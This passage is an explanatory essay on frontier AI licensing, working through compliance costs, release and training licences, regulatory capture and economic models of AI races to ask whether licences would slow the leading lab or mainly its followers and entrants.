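# Does Licensing Frontier AI Slow the Leading Developer, or Mainly Followers and Entrants?

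## What a frontier AI licence is and whom it could slow

A frontier AI licence is an official permission that a developer must obtain before training or releasing its most capable AI models. Legislators, academics and the heads of some AI companies have proposed such licences since 2023, usually to guard against catastrophic misuse or loss of control. No US statute requires one as of December 2026, though members of Congress have proposed several bills that would introduce licences or something close to them.

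Much of the argument over licensing is about which developers it would slow. If a licence mainly holds back small firms trying to enter the business, someone will still build a system of any given power at about the same date, because the first to build it was probably going to be a large company anyway. Holding back the company with the best model would delay that date, so a government that wants more time for safety research has to slow that company. A government mainly worried about criminals getting hold of a dangerous capability may benefit even from a rule that only reduces the number of developers, since fewer companies would end up offering that capability.

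### Leaders, followers and entrants

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time, whether or not the public can use the model that reached it. The leader is the developer whose best model is at the frontier. A follower is an established developer whose best model trails the leader's, and the lead is how many months it trails by. An entrant does not yet build models near the frontier but is trying to.

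In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models. As of December, the strongest public models still come from these three, and which of them leads depends on the test and often on who released last. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek are followers. A typical entrant is a start-up that has money and researchers but no competitive model. Anthropic was itself an entrant when former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, so a rule that shuts out entrants might also shut out a future leader.

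A capability spreads after the leader has reached it, as other developers start to offer it and more people use it. A rule can speed up the frontier while slowing this spread, or the reverse, although people tend to lump the two together as "progress".

Suppose the leader would reach a capability in January and a follower would reach it in July. A rule that delays only the follower by three months moves the follower's date to October and leaves the leader's unchanged. This slows the capability's spread but not the frontier. The frontier may even speed up if the leader gains engineers, chips and customers that the follower loses. If the rule instead delays only the leader by three months, the capability first exists in April. The follower still reaches it in July, so the gap between the first and second supplier halves. A leader that cannot use its chips for a larger training run may also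 use them to serve its existing models to more customers, which further speeds up spread.

Slowing the leader delays the frontier only until the nearest follower reaches the same point. If a rule delays the leader by ten months but doesn't delay a follower six months behind, the frontier is delayed by six months. In general, let *L* be the lead in months, *a* the months that the rule adds for the leader and *b* the months that it adds for the nearest follower. The frontier is delayed by the smaller of *a* and *L* + *b*, and the lead becomes *L* + *b* − *a*, which is negative if the follower has overtaken. For a follower outside the regulator's reach, *b* is zero. An American licence that did not bind Chinese developers, however strict, could therefore delay the world's most capable systems by no more than the American lead over those developers.

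The follower's pace depends partly on the leader's, which this arithmetic ignores. Followers learn from the leader, for example by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They cannot distil a model they have no access to, so holding back the leader's model may also slow some followers.

### Where the proposal came from

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide public in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate Judiciary subcommittee to back a new federal agency. Developers would need its licence for AI projects beyond a set level of capability, and it could withdraw a licence later. Microsoft's president made a similar proposal soon afterwards. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, wanted a regime like that of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether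 new medicines can be sold in the United States. Later that year, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models.

Some people were suspicious because a leading developer was asking for a licence. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), whose author chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, calls a licence an inherently anti-competitive way to enrich incumbents, the firms already established in an industry. The argument draws on the commission's licences for radio spectrum. Only the firms chosen for a licence could take part, and they grew into near-monopolies and turned their economic power into political power, which is one route to regulatory capture.

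This first-hand experience applies only partly to AI. Two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, so giving one firm a spectrum licence excludes another. A government need not ration AI licences this way and could grant one to every developer that passes the tests. The difficulty for an entrant would then be the cost of passing. Brookings notes that AI algorithms are not scarce as the airwaves are, and raises a different objection, that freely available open models would let people run "pirate AI" outside any licensing system, as pirate stations broadcast without a permit. That objection concerns the spread of AI, and someone running a downloaded model on a laptop does not affect when the leader finishes its next one.

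Some developers still support licensing. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, backed only transparency laws. By 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was asking for a requirement that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power, and for a government power to block models that present unacceptable risks. He mainly compares this to the regulation of aircraft by the body that certifies them, though he also mentions drugs, and he accepts that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

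### Permission to train, permission to release, and weaker rules

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides frontier model development into three stages, any of which a government could license: setting up a large cluster of AI chips, training the model on it, and deploying the model. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer the finished model to customers.

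A training licence is official permission that a developer needs before it may train a model. A release licence is permission to offer a finished model to users. The two can overlap. Smith notes that a release licence could carry conditions on how the developer trained the model, and a developer would have to plan for those from the first day of training even though no official had to approve the training run.

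The usual argument for licensing training as well is that a model can do harm before anyone releases it. Smith points out that a foreign state could steal a model from a badly secured cluster while the developer is still training it. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, raise the same concern by comparing models with drugs. There is little risk that someone will seize a drug that failed its trials and put it to another use, but a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are much easier to steal and use.

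Members of Congress have proposed both a training licence and a release licence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported on 23 September that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to ban AI superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, describes the resulting bill as a permit system for work on "advanced" AI, which makes it a training licence. The department's secretary would define "advanced" and could adjust the definition as the technology improves, and the worst offenders would face up to 20 years in prison. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a release licence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime, in which a developer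 needs approval before it can release an advanced model.

Other rules resemble licensing but work differently. Registration requires a developer to tell the government who it is and what it is building. A disclosure duty requires it to publish or report information such as its safety procedures, test results or serious incidents. Under voluntary testing, officials examine a model if the developer agrees. Carpenter and Ezell reserve the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which the regulator requires a firm to run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report certain test results, but no approval depended on them.

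Most American rules now in force for frontier models are of these weaker kinds. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Even the reporting duties differ. New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline, while California's deadlines vary with severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. At the federal level, the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409 as a voluntary framework for review before release. But the Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees the handling of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as government approval in practice, because OpenAI limited the model at official request until the administration cleared it in July.

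The word "licence" can mislead because the licence may not go to the developer. The July version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, as the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) summarised it, would license the private organisations that check developers. Developers would register with an official in the Commerce Department and report incidents to that official.

Several proposals would also let the government block a model without making every developer wait for approval. The Senate talks that Stan describes, among John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were moving towards this approach in September. Officials could stop the release of certain models they judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The difference matters a lot for the speed of development, because an overworked regulator who doesn't respond holds up the developer under a licence but lets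 the model through under a power to block.

It is hard to tell from a licence's text how its burden would be divided among developers. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the main burden of approval regulation comes from the experiments a firm must run beforehand, more than from the agency's decision. When they wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic already had staff documenting assessments of catastrophic risk, while an entrant would have to hire such staff. But the leader brings the regulator a model with abilities nobody has tested before, and that review could easily take the longest.

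### The model that stays inside the company

A release licence still lets the developer use an unreleased model internally. While officials study the application, the company's engineers can use the model to write code, plan experiments and help build its successor. This exception is substantial because, according to Amodei, AI models went in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

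A release licence therefore does not directly delay the frontier. The developer has the new capability as soon as the model works, and the licence only changes when customers get it. Rivals cannot study or distil the model until they have access to it, so a long review may widen the leader's lead. The licence could still slow the leader by reducing its revenue. A company that cannot sell its best model for six months has less money for the next training run, and its investors may grow less patient. That loss matters little to a company with large reserves or strong sales of older models, but much more to one whose finances depend on a single release.

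Some newer bills are meant to close this gap. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from early December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Hashim and colleagues report that it would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require developers to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". Of the current proposals in Congress, the draft comes closest to a direct speed limit on the leader, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

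A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have the same body track how AI systems research and develop later models, but developers would not need permission to use them this way. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to pace automated AI development deliberately. Amodei's plan falls between the two bills. It would require testers to examine four risks, including automated research, but the power it proposes is to block deployment. If deployment means release to customers, as most of the essay suggests, a company could use a model for automated research for months before the government had any say.

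### Why drugs and reactors

Drugs and nuclear reactors are the main historical comparisons because firms in both industries have long needed official permission to sell or build, and records show who obtained it and how long they waited. Carpenter and Ezell add that a firm can hardly develop a new medicine or reactor without the regulator noticing.

AI fits the pattern less well. A drug is one molecule, while developers and their customers keep modifying a model after training, and it is unclear which changes would make it a new product that needs a new licence. A strict rule would most burden companies that update their models often. Amodei also says that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, far longer than an AI developer's lead, which is counted in months. The drug record is therefore more useful for judging which firms would wait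 longest than for estimating how long an AI developer would wait.

Evidence on whom licensing would delay comes from economic models of compliance costs and of races between developers, statistical studies of drug approval, and the history of American reactor licensing. The evidence from AI itself includes estimates of compliance costs, the record of the 2026 US reviews and of China's registration system, and measurements of how quickly followers catch up.

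## Economic models of compliance cost and delay

Getting a licence takes money and time. The expense burdens small firms most, because much of the cost of an application is the same for every applicant. It is harder to say which firms the delay hurts, because a three-month wait is equally long for rich and poor companies, and the damage depends on what rivals do in the meantime.

### Fixed cost and the size of the budget

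Let *F* be a developer's annual fixed compliance cost, the part that does not grow with the size of the firm, and let *B* be its annual development budget. The burden is *F*/*B*, the share of the budget spent on this cost.

Suppose, hypothetically, that every applicant must spend $50 million a year on safety staff, tests and paperwork. An entrant with an annual budget of $100 million loses half of it, so a year of development work takes two. A leader with a budget of $10 billion loses 0.5 per cent, or about two days of work a year. To keep its full $100 million for development, the entrant must raise $150 million from investors, a third of which goes on compliance.

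Other compliance costs, such as securing data centres, grow with the developer's size. If these take the same share *c* of every budget, the total burden is *F*/*B* + *c*, and only the first term differs between a large firm and a small one. The leader's model may also cost more to test because it is the most novel. But to bear the same burden as the entrant in this example, the leader would have to spend $5 billion a year on compliance, a hundred times as much as the entrant.

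Legislators can reduce this effect by exempting developers below some threshold. The entrant then pays nothing until its models come close to the frontier, by which time it has probably raised more money. If it has a budget of $1 billion when it crosses the threshold, the same $50 million is 5 per cent of that budget.

Fixed compliance costs have burdened small firms more than large ones in other industries. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relays two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large, established drug companies can bear the expense of proving a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking rules led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman accepts that such rules may do good on balance. However, his examples concern which firms stay in the market and offer little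 evidence about whether regulation slows development at the leading firm.

### Who sells alone, and for how long

The earlier arithmetic for development delays also applies to release dates. If the regulator takes *D1* months to review the leader's model and *D2* months to review the follower's, a leader that is *L* months ahead sells without a rival for *L* + *D2* − *D1* months.

With a lead of six months and a three-month review for the leader, the outcome depends on how the regulator treats the follower. Month 0 is when the leader's model is ready:

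| Rule | Leader starts selling | Follower starts selling | Leader sells alone for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No licence for either | month 0 | month 6 | 6 months |
| Follower exempt (*D2* = 0) | month 3 | month 6 | 3 months |
| Equal reviews (*D2* = 3) | month 3 | month 9 | 6 months |
| Slower review for follower (*D2* = 5) | month 3 | month 11 | 8 months |

Suppose a three-month review delays the leader, which would otherwise have a six-month head start with customers. Exempting the follower halves that head start, so the follower gains. If the follower instead waits five months for its own review, the head start grows to eight months and the follower loses. If both reviews take three months, the head start is unchanged, but customers wait three months longer for both developers' products.

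Licensing may not benefit the leader even when the follower's review takes longer, because the leader earns nothing from its new model during its own review. Suppose the follower's model is ready six months after the leader's, and both models earn money until a year after the leader's is ready. Without licensing, the leader sells alone for six months and against the follower for six. If the leader's review takes three months and the follower's takes five, the leader sells alone for eight months and against the follower for one. It gains two months of exclusive sales but loses five months of shared sales, so it earns more overall only if competition would cut its monthly earnings by more than 60 per cent. That could happen where customers switch easily and prices fall fast, but the condition is hard to meet.

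There are reasons to expect *D1* to be smaller than *D2*, and reasons to expect the opposite. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies have strong reason to behave well before the regulator because they depend on future approvals, and that a good reputation with the regulator can shorten the expected wait. This would help established developers but not newcomers. (Carpenter also explains incumbents' shorter waits without assuming regulatory capture, and the drug data can be used to test that explanation.) On the other hand, when a follower applies with a model similar to the leader's, officials have already learned how to test such a model, which could shorten the follower's wait.

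### A single delay and a slower cycle

Licensing can delay each release without reducing the rate of progress. Suppose the leading developer finishes a new model every January and July and waits three months for each release licence. Customers get the models in April and October, which is still two a year. After ten years, the best capability available to customers is still only three months behind where it would have been without licensing. The developer's best internal model is not delayed at all, as long as work continues during the reviews.

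Licensing causes a lasting slowdown in progress only if the developer must wait for approval of one model before it starts training the next. In that case, a three-month review lengthens a six-month cycle to nine months and cuts the number of generations per year by a third, from 2 to about 1.33. After three years the developer has finished four generations instead of six, and the gap keeps growing.

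However, if the developer can apply for a training licence for its next run while the current one is still going, the review fits inside the existing cycle and causes delay only if it takes longer than six months. The order of the steps can therefore matter more than the length of the review.

In November 2026, Anthropic voluntarily adopted a one-time delay and a recurring one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, says that the company put off pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new advanced model before using it to help build later ones. Amodei recommends a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

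With a six-month cycle, a 14-day wait would remove about 7 per cent of generations per year, a 60-day wait about a quarter and a 90-day wait about a third. These are upper limits, because engineers and older models can continue the same research during the wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that no progress happens during the 14 days. Even then, if AI gets beyond human control after six more generations, the policy would delay this by 84 days, which Häggström considers hopelessly little.

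That criticism seems right for a six-month cycle, but a fixed wait has more effect when development is faster. If AI did so much of the research that a generation took a month, a 14-day wait would cut the number of generations by about a third. A 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year however fast the research became, provided each generation needed the last one's help. So "speed limit" is a fair name for the proposal, even though it would hardly slow development at today's pace.

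### How a release delay could still slow development

How much the lost revenue matters depends on how fast sales are growing. If a company's revenue doubles every six months as its models improve, releasing every model three months late leaves it with about 29 per cent less revenue at any given date. In the extreme case, a company can pay for each training run only from sales of the previous model, so it cannot start the next run until that model is licensed and some customers have paid. The release delay then lengthens every cycle, just as a legal delay to the start of training would. The largest developers are far from this case because they can also raise money from investors.

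Investors might provide less money if they expected long reviews, but the evidence from 2026 suggests that they either don't expect them or don't mind. Free Systems' *AI's TACO Trade* notes that markets reacted little when Anthropic's model Claude Fable went offline in June, whereas the release of a strong Chinese model in January 2025 had wiped out historic sums in a day. It suggests, while admitting this is impossible to prove, that investors did not believe President Trump would really slow AI down. If so, they were calm because they expected a short interruption, and their reaction is little guide to how they would treat a permanent licensing system. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news of its voluntary delays, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives little sign that a six-week delay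 worries shareholders.

The developer also loses customer feedback during a review. Customers use a model in ways its makers did not think of, and their complaints and failed tasks show what to fix in the next one. Employees can supply some of this feedback, especially on coding, where they are heavy users themselves, but they are a poor substitute for doctors or accountants. However, a model that is not yet serving customers leaves chips free for research, so a short review might slightly speed up the next model.

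### How a firm can gain from a rule that costs it money

So far the leader has gained from licensing only by accident, when the rule hurt others more. Economists have long suspected that firms seek out such rules. In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. Later writers treated this as the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase there.

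Stigler argued that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry rather than simply ask the state for cash. Newcomers would claim a share of the cash, while a barrier to entry keeps the benefit for the firms already there. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers fell even though road freight was growing immensely and more than 5,000 applicants a year sought interstate certificates.

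Those regulators could reject an applicant because the market already had enough firms. Their record, like that of radio spectrum licensing, is therefore a poor guide to an AI licence unless the law also lets officials consider whether another developer is needed.

Stigler also described limits on what an industry can get. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Regulatory procedure is also slow and expensive for the regulated firms. Stigler acknowledged that some rules burden the whole industry, but called them exceptional. ProMarket's fifty-year retrospective lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness.

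*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) is closer to the contest between a leader and its followers than Stigler's theory, which is about an industry against outsiders. A firm that cuts its prices below cost to drive out a competitor loses money in the meantime, and the competitor may guess that the price cuts will soon end. Raising the competitor's costs is often a better plan. A rival with higher costs produces less and charges more, so the first firm gains at once, even if the rival survives. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) adds that the firm need not have classical market power to do this.

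Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs, those that rise with each unit sold. But a licence mostly imposes a fixed cost. Once a follower has paid it, serving another customer costs no more than before, so the follower has no new reason to raise its prices. The leader benefits only if the cost keeps a firm out or takes money the firm would have spent on catching up. Both effects are strong for an entrant but weak for a follower with billions to spend.

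Rules can benefit some of the firms they regulate even if nobody planned it. In *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas (1985) studied how American workplace-safety and environmental rules affected wages and profits. They distinguished compliance asymmetries, where a rule costs some firms more than others even when it is enforced evenly, from enforcement asymmetries, where officials pursue some firms harder. Either can leave a regulated firm better off if it gains more from its rivals' burdens than the rule directly costs it. Bartel and Thomas found that large, unionised firms in the northern "Frostbelt" were gaining wealth at the expense of small, non-union firms in the "Sunbelt".

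This is good evidence that a costly rule can enrich the firms it covers, but it concerns profits and wages in older industries. A richer AI leader could spend the money on faster research, or it could put less effort into research because it has fewer rivals. Which is more likely is a question for models of AI races.

### Do labs ask for licences because licences protect them?

The record of who has asked for AI licensing is more mixed than many critics suggest when they argue that licences must protect large labs because large labs ask for them.

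In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft wanted a licensing agency. Axios reported that year that Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies with expertise in their own sectors, and that IBM called licensing "an enormous obstacle". Stability AI, a smaller developer of open models, feared that licensing would let a handful of firms continue cutting-edge research and shut out nearly everyone else. Meta had taken no position. Senator Hawley, who was proposing a licence, said it would defeat the purpose if only major corporations could qualify.

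The four companies' positions fit better with the idea that a licence protects the technical leader than with the idea that it protects big companies in general. OpenAI, which had the strongest model at the time, and Microsoft, its main backer, supported licensing, while Google and IBM, which were behind, objected to a new agency. But four companies are a very small sample, and objecting to a new agency is not quite the same as objecting to any approval requirement.

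By 2026 Anthropic was the main advocate. In June Amodei asked for binding tests and a government power to block releases. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the company would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. In September Amodei called for slower development of capabilities. Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) counted all four of the biggest labs in favour of a slower pace.

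They agreed less about enforcement. Amodei's November proposals would let the government block a training run as well as a release, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, calls close to a licence to train. In an essay published the same day, OpenAI also favoured limits on capability but named no role for government, though it had asked for a licensing agency in 2023.

Critics describe several ways that self-interest shapes the rules. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites the policy analyst Adam Thierer's view that incumbents often write AI regulation, and adds that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) finds that since the printing press, fear of new technologies has repeatedly led to special laws that entrench incumbents, and argues for relying on the common law. Karpf (2026) makes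 the most specific charge in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, saying that Amodei's concern seems genuine but that Anthropic supports only rules that give it an advantage, for instance by making everyone adopt tests and audits that it already carries out.

Karpf alleges a compliance asymmetry of the kind that Bartel and Thomas studied. A company that already pays for the tests faces almost no new cost when they become compulsory, while its rivals face the full *F*. It would be odd to hold this against the tests themselves, since any rule that requires care gives the same advantage to companies that are already careful. But it does mean that Anthropic can support compulsory tests at little extra cost to itself.

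The labs reply that they want rules that bind only themselves and their peers. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint targeted only a small number of very advanced models. Parekh reports that the November framework would likewise cover only companies at or near the frontier. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions accusations of regulatory capture as a consequence of having argued for regulation, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. An exemption for small firms answers Stability AI's worry about entrants, but it doesn't help a follower that is close enough to the frontier to be covered and has yet to build a testing team.

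An incumbent that supports a rule expects to do better under it than under the alternative it foresees. If that alternative is a harsher law, fifty different state laws or a public backlash, the company may favour a rule that slows it down. It may also want to slow down but fear doing so alone. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone fits this explanation, because waiting alone raises *D1* and leaves *D2* at zero, while a law that binds all the leading labs equally preserves the head start. A leader would ask for binding rules whether it wanted protection from its rivals or an agreement to slow down with them, so an observer cannot infer from the request alone which effect the rule would have.

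Supporting regulation in general also commits a company to little. Paul Barrett of New York University predicted in 2023 that the companies would welcome regulation in principle and then find fault with every actual bill, as they had with social media. Their positions on the details of a bill are therefore more informative. A leader seeking protection would want expensive paperwork, long reviews for newcomers and automatic approval for models already on sale, whereas a leader seeking a truce would want equal waiting times and outside checks for every developer, including itself.

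Anthropic's current proposals mostly resemble a truce. Amodei now prefers to block models that reach set capability levels without matching safeguards, rather than cap the computing power each company may use for capabilities research. The leader would reach each level first, so it would be the first to stop if its safeguards fell short. But if it had the best safeguards, it could continue while a follower with a similar model and weaker safeguards had to wait.

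## Models of AI races: whether the leader slows when rivals are held back

The arithmetic so far assumes that a leader keeps its own pace unless a rule delays it. But a leader may be hurrying mainly because a rival is close behind. A licence that bound only followers or entrants might then slow the frontier without applying to the leader. Several models of AI races bear on this, though most are mainly about safety, which they assume a lab gains by giving up speed.

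### Why labs hurry in Gan's model

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the timing of a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Several identical labs each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research, and keep to that share throughout the period. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to customers.

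A lab that spends more on research finishes sooner, but with sharply diminishing returns. Halving the share spent on research from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the time to finish only from 18 months to 22. Spending more also creates more danger, because safety knowledge builds up with time and a faster lab reaches dangerous capabilities knowing less about how to control them. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's payoff.

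Suppose a lab considers taking one month longer. The delay discounts its payoff by *r*, which is 0.25 per cent a month. The lab also loses ground in a contest for a commercial prize, in which a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. The delay reduces the danger, but with *N* equally dangerous labs, each accounts for only 1/*N* of it. One lab's delay therefore reduces the danger by only 1/*N* as much as if all of them took the extra month.

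Racing labs therefore accept another month only if the same delay by all of them would reduce the cumulative hazard (for small risks, roughly the probability of catastrophe) by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *κ* measures how strongly the contest rewards early arrival and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. With three labs, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, this threshold is 8.3 per cent a month, and the contest contributes 7.5 of that. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets one research share for every lab so as to maximise their joint payoff. Nobody can then get ahead, and the rule takes account of all the danger, so the threshold drops to *r*, or 0.25 per cent.

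In the model, three racing labs use half their compute for research, finish in 18 months and run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they use 0.06 per cent of it for research, take 69 months and run a 6 per cent risk.

The figures for the race are inputs. Gan took the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the number of labs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on research, and chose *κ* to make them do so. The size of the prize and the growth of compute are assumptions too. The 69 months is a result, but it depends heavily on the assumed danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent, the common rule sets research at 0.72 per cent, which gives about 48 months by Gan's formula for arrival dates.

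No value of *κ* reproduces the assumed race if the takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed, or if the risk at full speed is below about 12 per cent. In the low-risk case, labs would spend more than half their compute on research even without a prize for arriving early. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but those estimates are not specific to a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than average.

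### Fewer labs

Gan's main results for different numbers of labs suggest that shutting out competitors would slow the frontier considerably:

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
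| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Going from three labs to two adds almost ten months. But Gan holds the industry's total danger constant, at any given research share, when the number of labs changes. Each lab's share of the danger therefore rises from a third to half, and the remaining labs become more careful partly because each is more dangerous in Gan's model. Closing one company would not make another company's AI models more dangerous.

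Gan also gives a formula in which each lab's danger stays the same however many labs there are. The threshold is then 7.5 per cent a month with two labs, 8.3 with three, 8.0 with four and 7.5 with five, so labs race hardest when there are three. Cutting three labs to two lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to only about 20, while cutting five to three shortens it from about 20 months to 18. The total danger still falls in both cases, because fewer labs are creating it. This second formula seems the better guide to how a licence would affect the speed of the frontier, and it gives little reason to expect that excluding firms would slow the rest.

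Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, also finds that having fewer developers can increase risk. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make it more competitive, but everyone's risk depends on the developer with the loosest restrictions. With *N* developers, the gain from loosening a little more is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which is 0.25 for two developers, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The gain shrinks because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner when there are more competitors. Developers are therefore most reckless when there are two of them, provided the prize is small compared with the loss from a catastrophe. Having a single developer is still safer than having two or more.

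Polborn later co-wrote a paper with the opposite result, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026). In its model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and splitting the industry's resources among more firms raises total speed. The worry in section one that a leader might speed up by hiring an excluded rival's engineers looks weaker here, because merging two firms' resources reduces the share that goes into speed. However, giving each firm more resources without changing the number of firms always brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner.

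In the model, firms also race when their number exceeds a critical level, even though each expects AGI to harm it more than help it. UChicago Harris (2026) explains in a summary of the paper that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

### One lab held back

A follower delayed by a licence is still in the race. Gan models a similar case by holding one of three labs at a low research share and letting the other two respond. The experiment is about voluntary restraint, but the other two labs would face the same calculation if a regulator imposed it.

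If one lab spends only 10 per cent of its compute on research, the others cut their share from 50 per cent to 46. The restrained lab then takes about 28 months by the arrival formula, and its rivals take about 18.5. A ten-month delay to one lab therefore delays the frontier by about two weeks. If the restrained lab spends only 0.06 per cent, its rivals still spend 35 per cent and finish in about 20 months. The risk falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule at that share would achieve.

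The response is weak because the two remaining labs still compete with each other. Each now has a better chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose from a catastrophe, but an extra month's head start also matters more in a close contest between two. Near an even race among three labs, a small restriction on one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what a lab keeps without it, and speed up if it is worth less. Gan assumes a prize exactly three times as large, so even the direction of the response to a small delay is uncertain.

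Making followers faster could slow the race more than holding them back. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could gain a lead by hurrying, and Gan finds that the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, so being ahead still brings some reward.

### When one lab is already ahead

The labs in Gan's model start out equal, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives teams different capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level.

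When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader takes as many safety precautions as its lead over the second team allows. If a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster, the leader's safety level equals that lead. In that case, a leader with capability 0.8 facing a second team at 0.6 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If a regulator pushes the second team down to 0.3, the leader raises its safety level to 0.5. The leader's score, which is its capability minus its safety level, falls from 0.6 to 0.3. In both cases it just matches the score the second team could reach with no precautions.

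If the score stands for speed, the leader goes only as fast as its nearest rival forces it to. Teams in third place or lower don't affect the leader's speed. Adding teams still raises the average danger in this version, because a larger field is more likely to contain a close second. But the score only determines who wins, and the model doesn't include time. A real leader could add precautions by hiring more safety staff without delaying any release.

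Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a less reassuring result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change how fast they advance their AI capability at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' maximum speed of 1. If the more advanced firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

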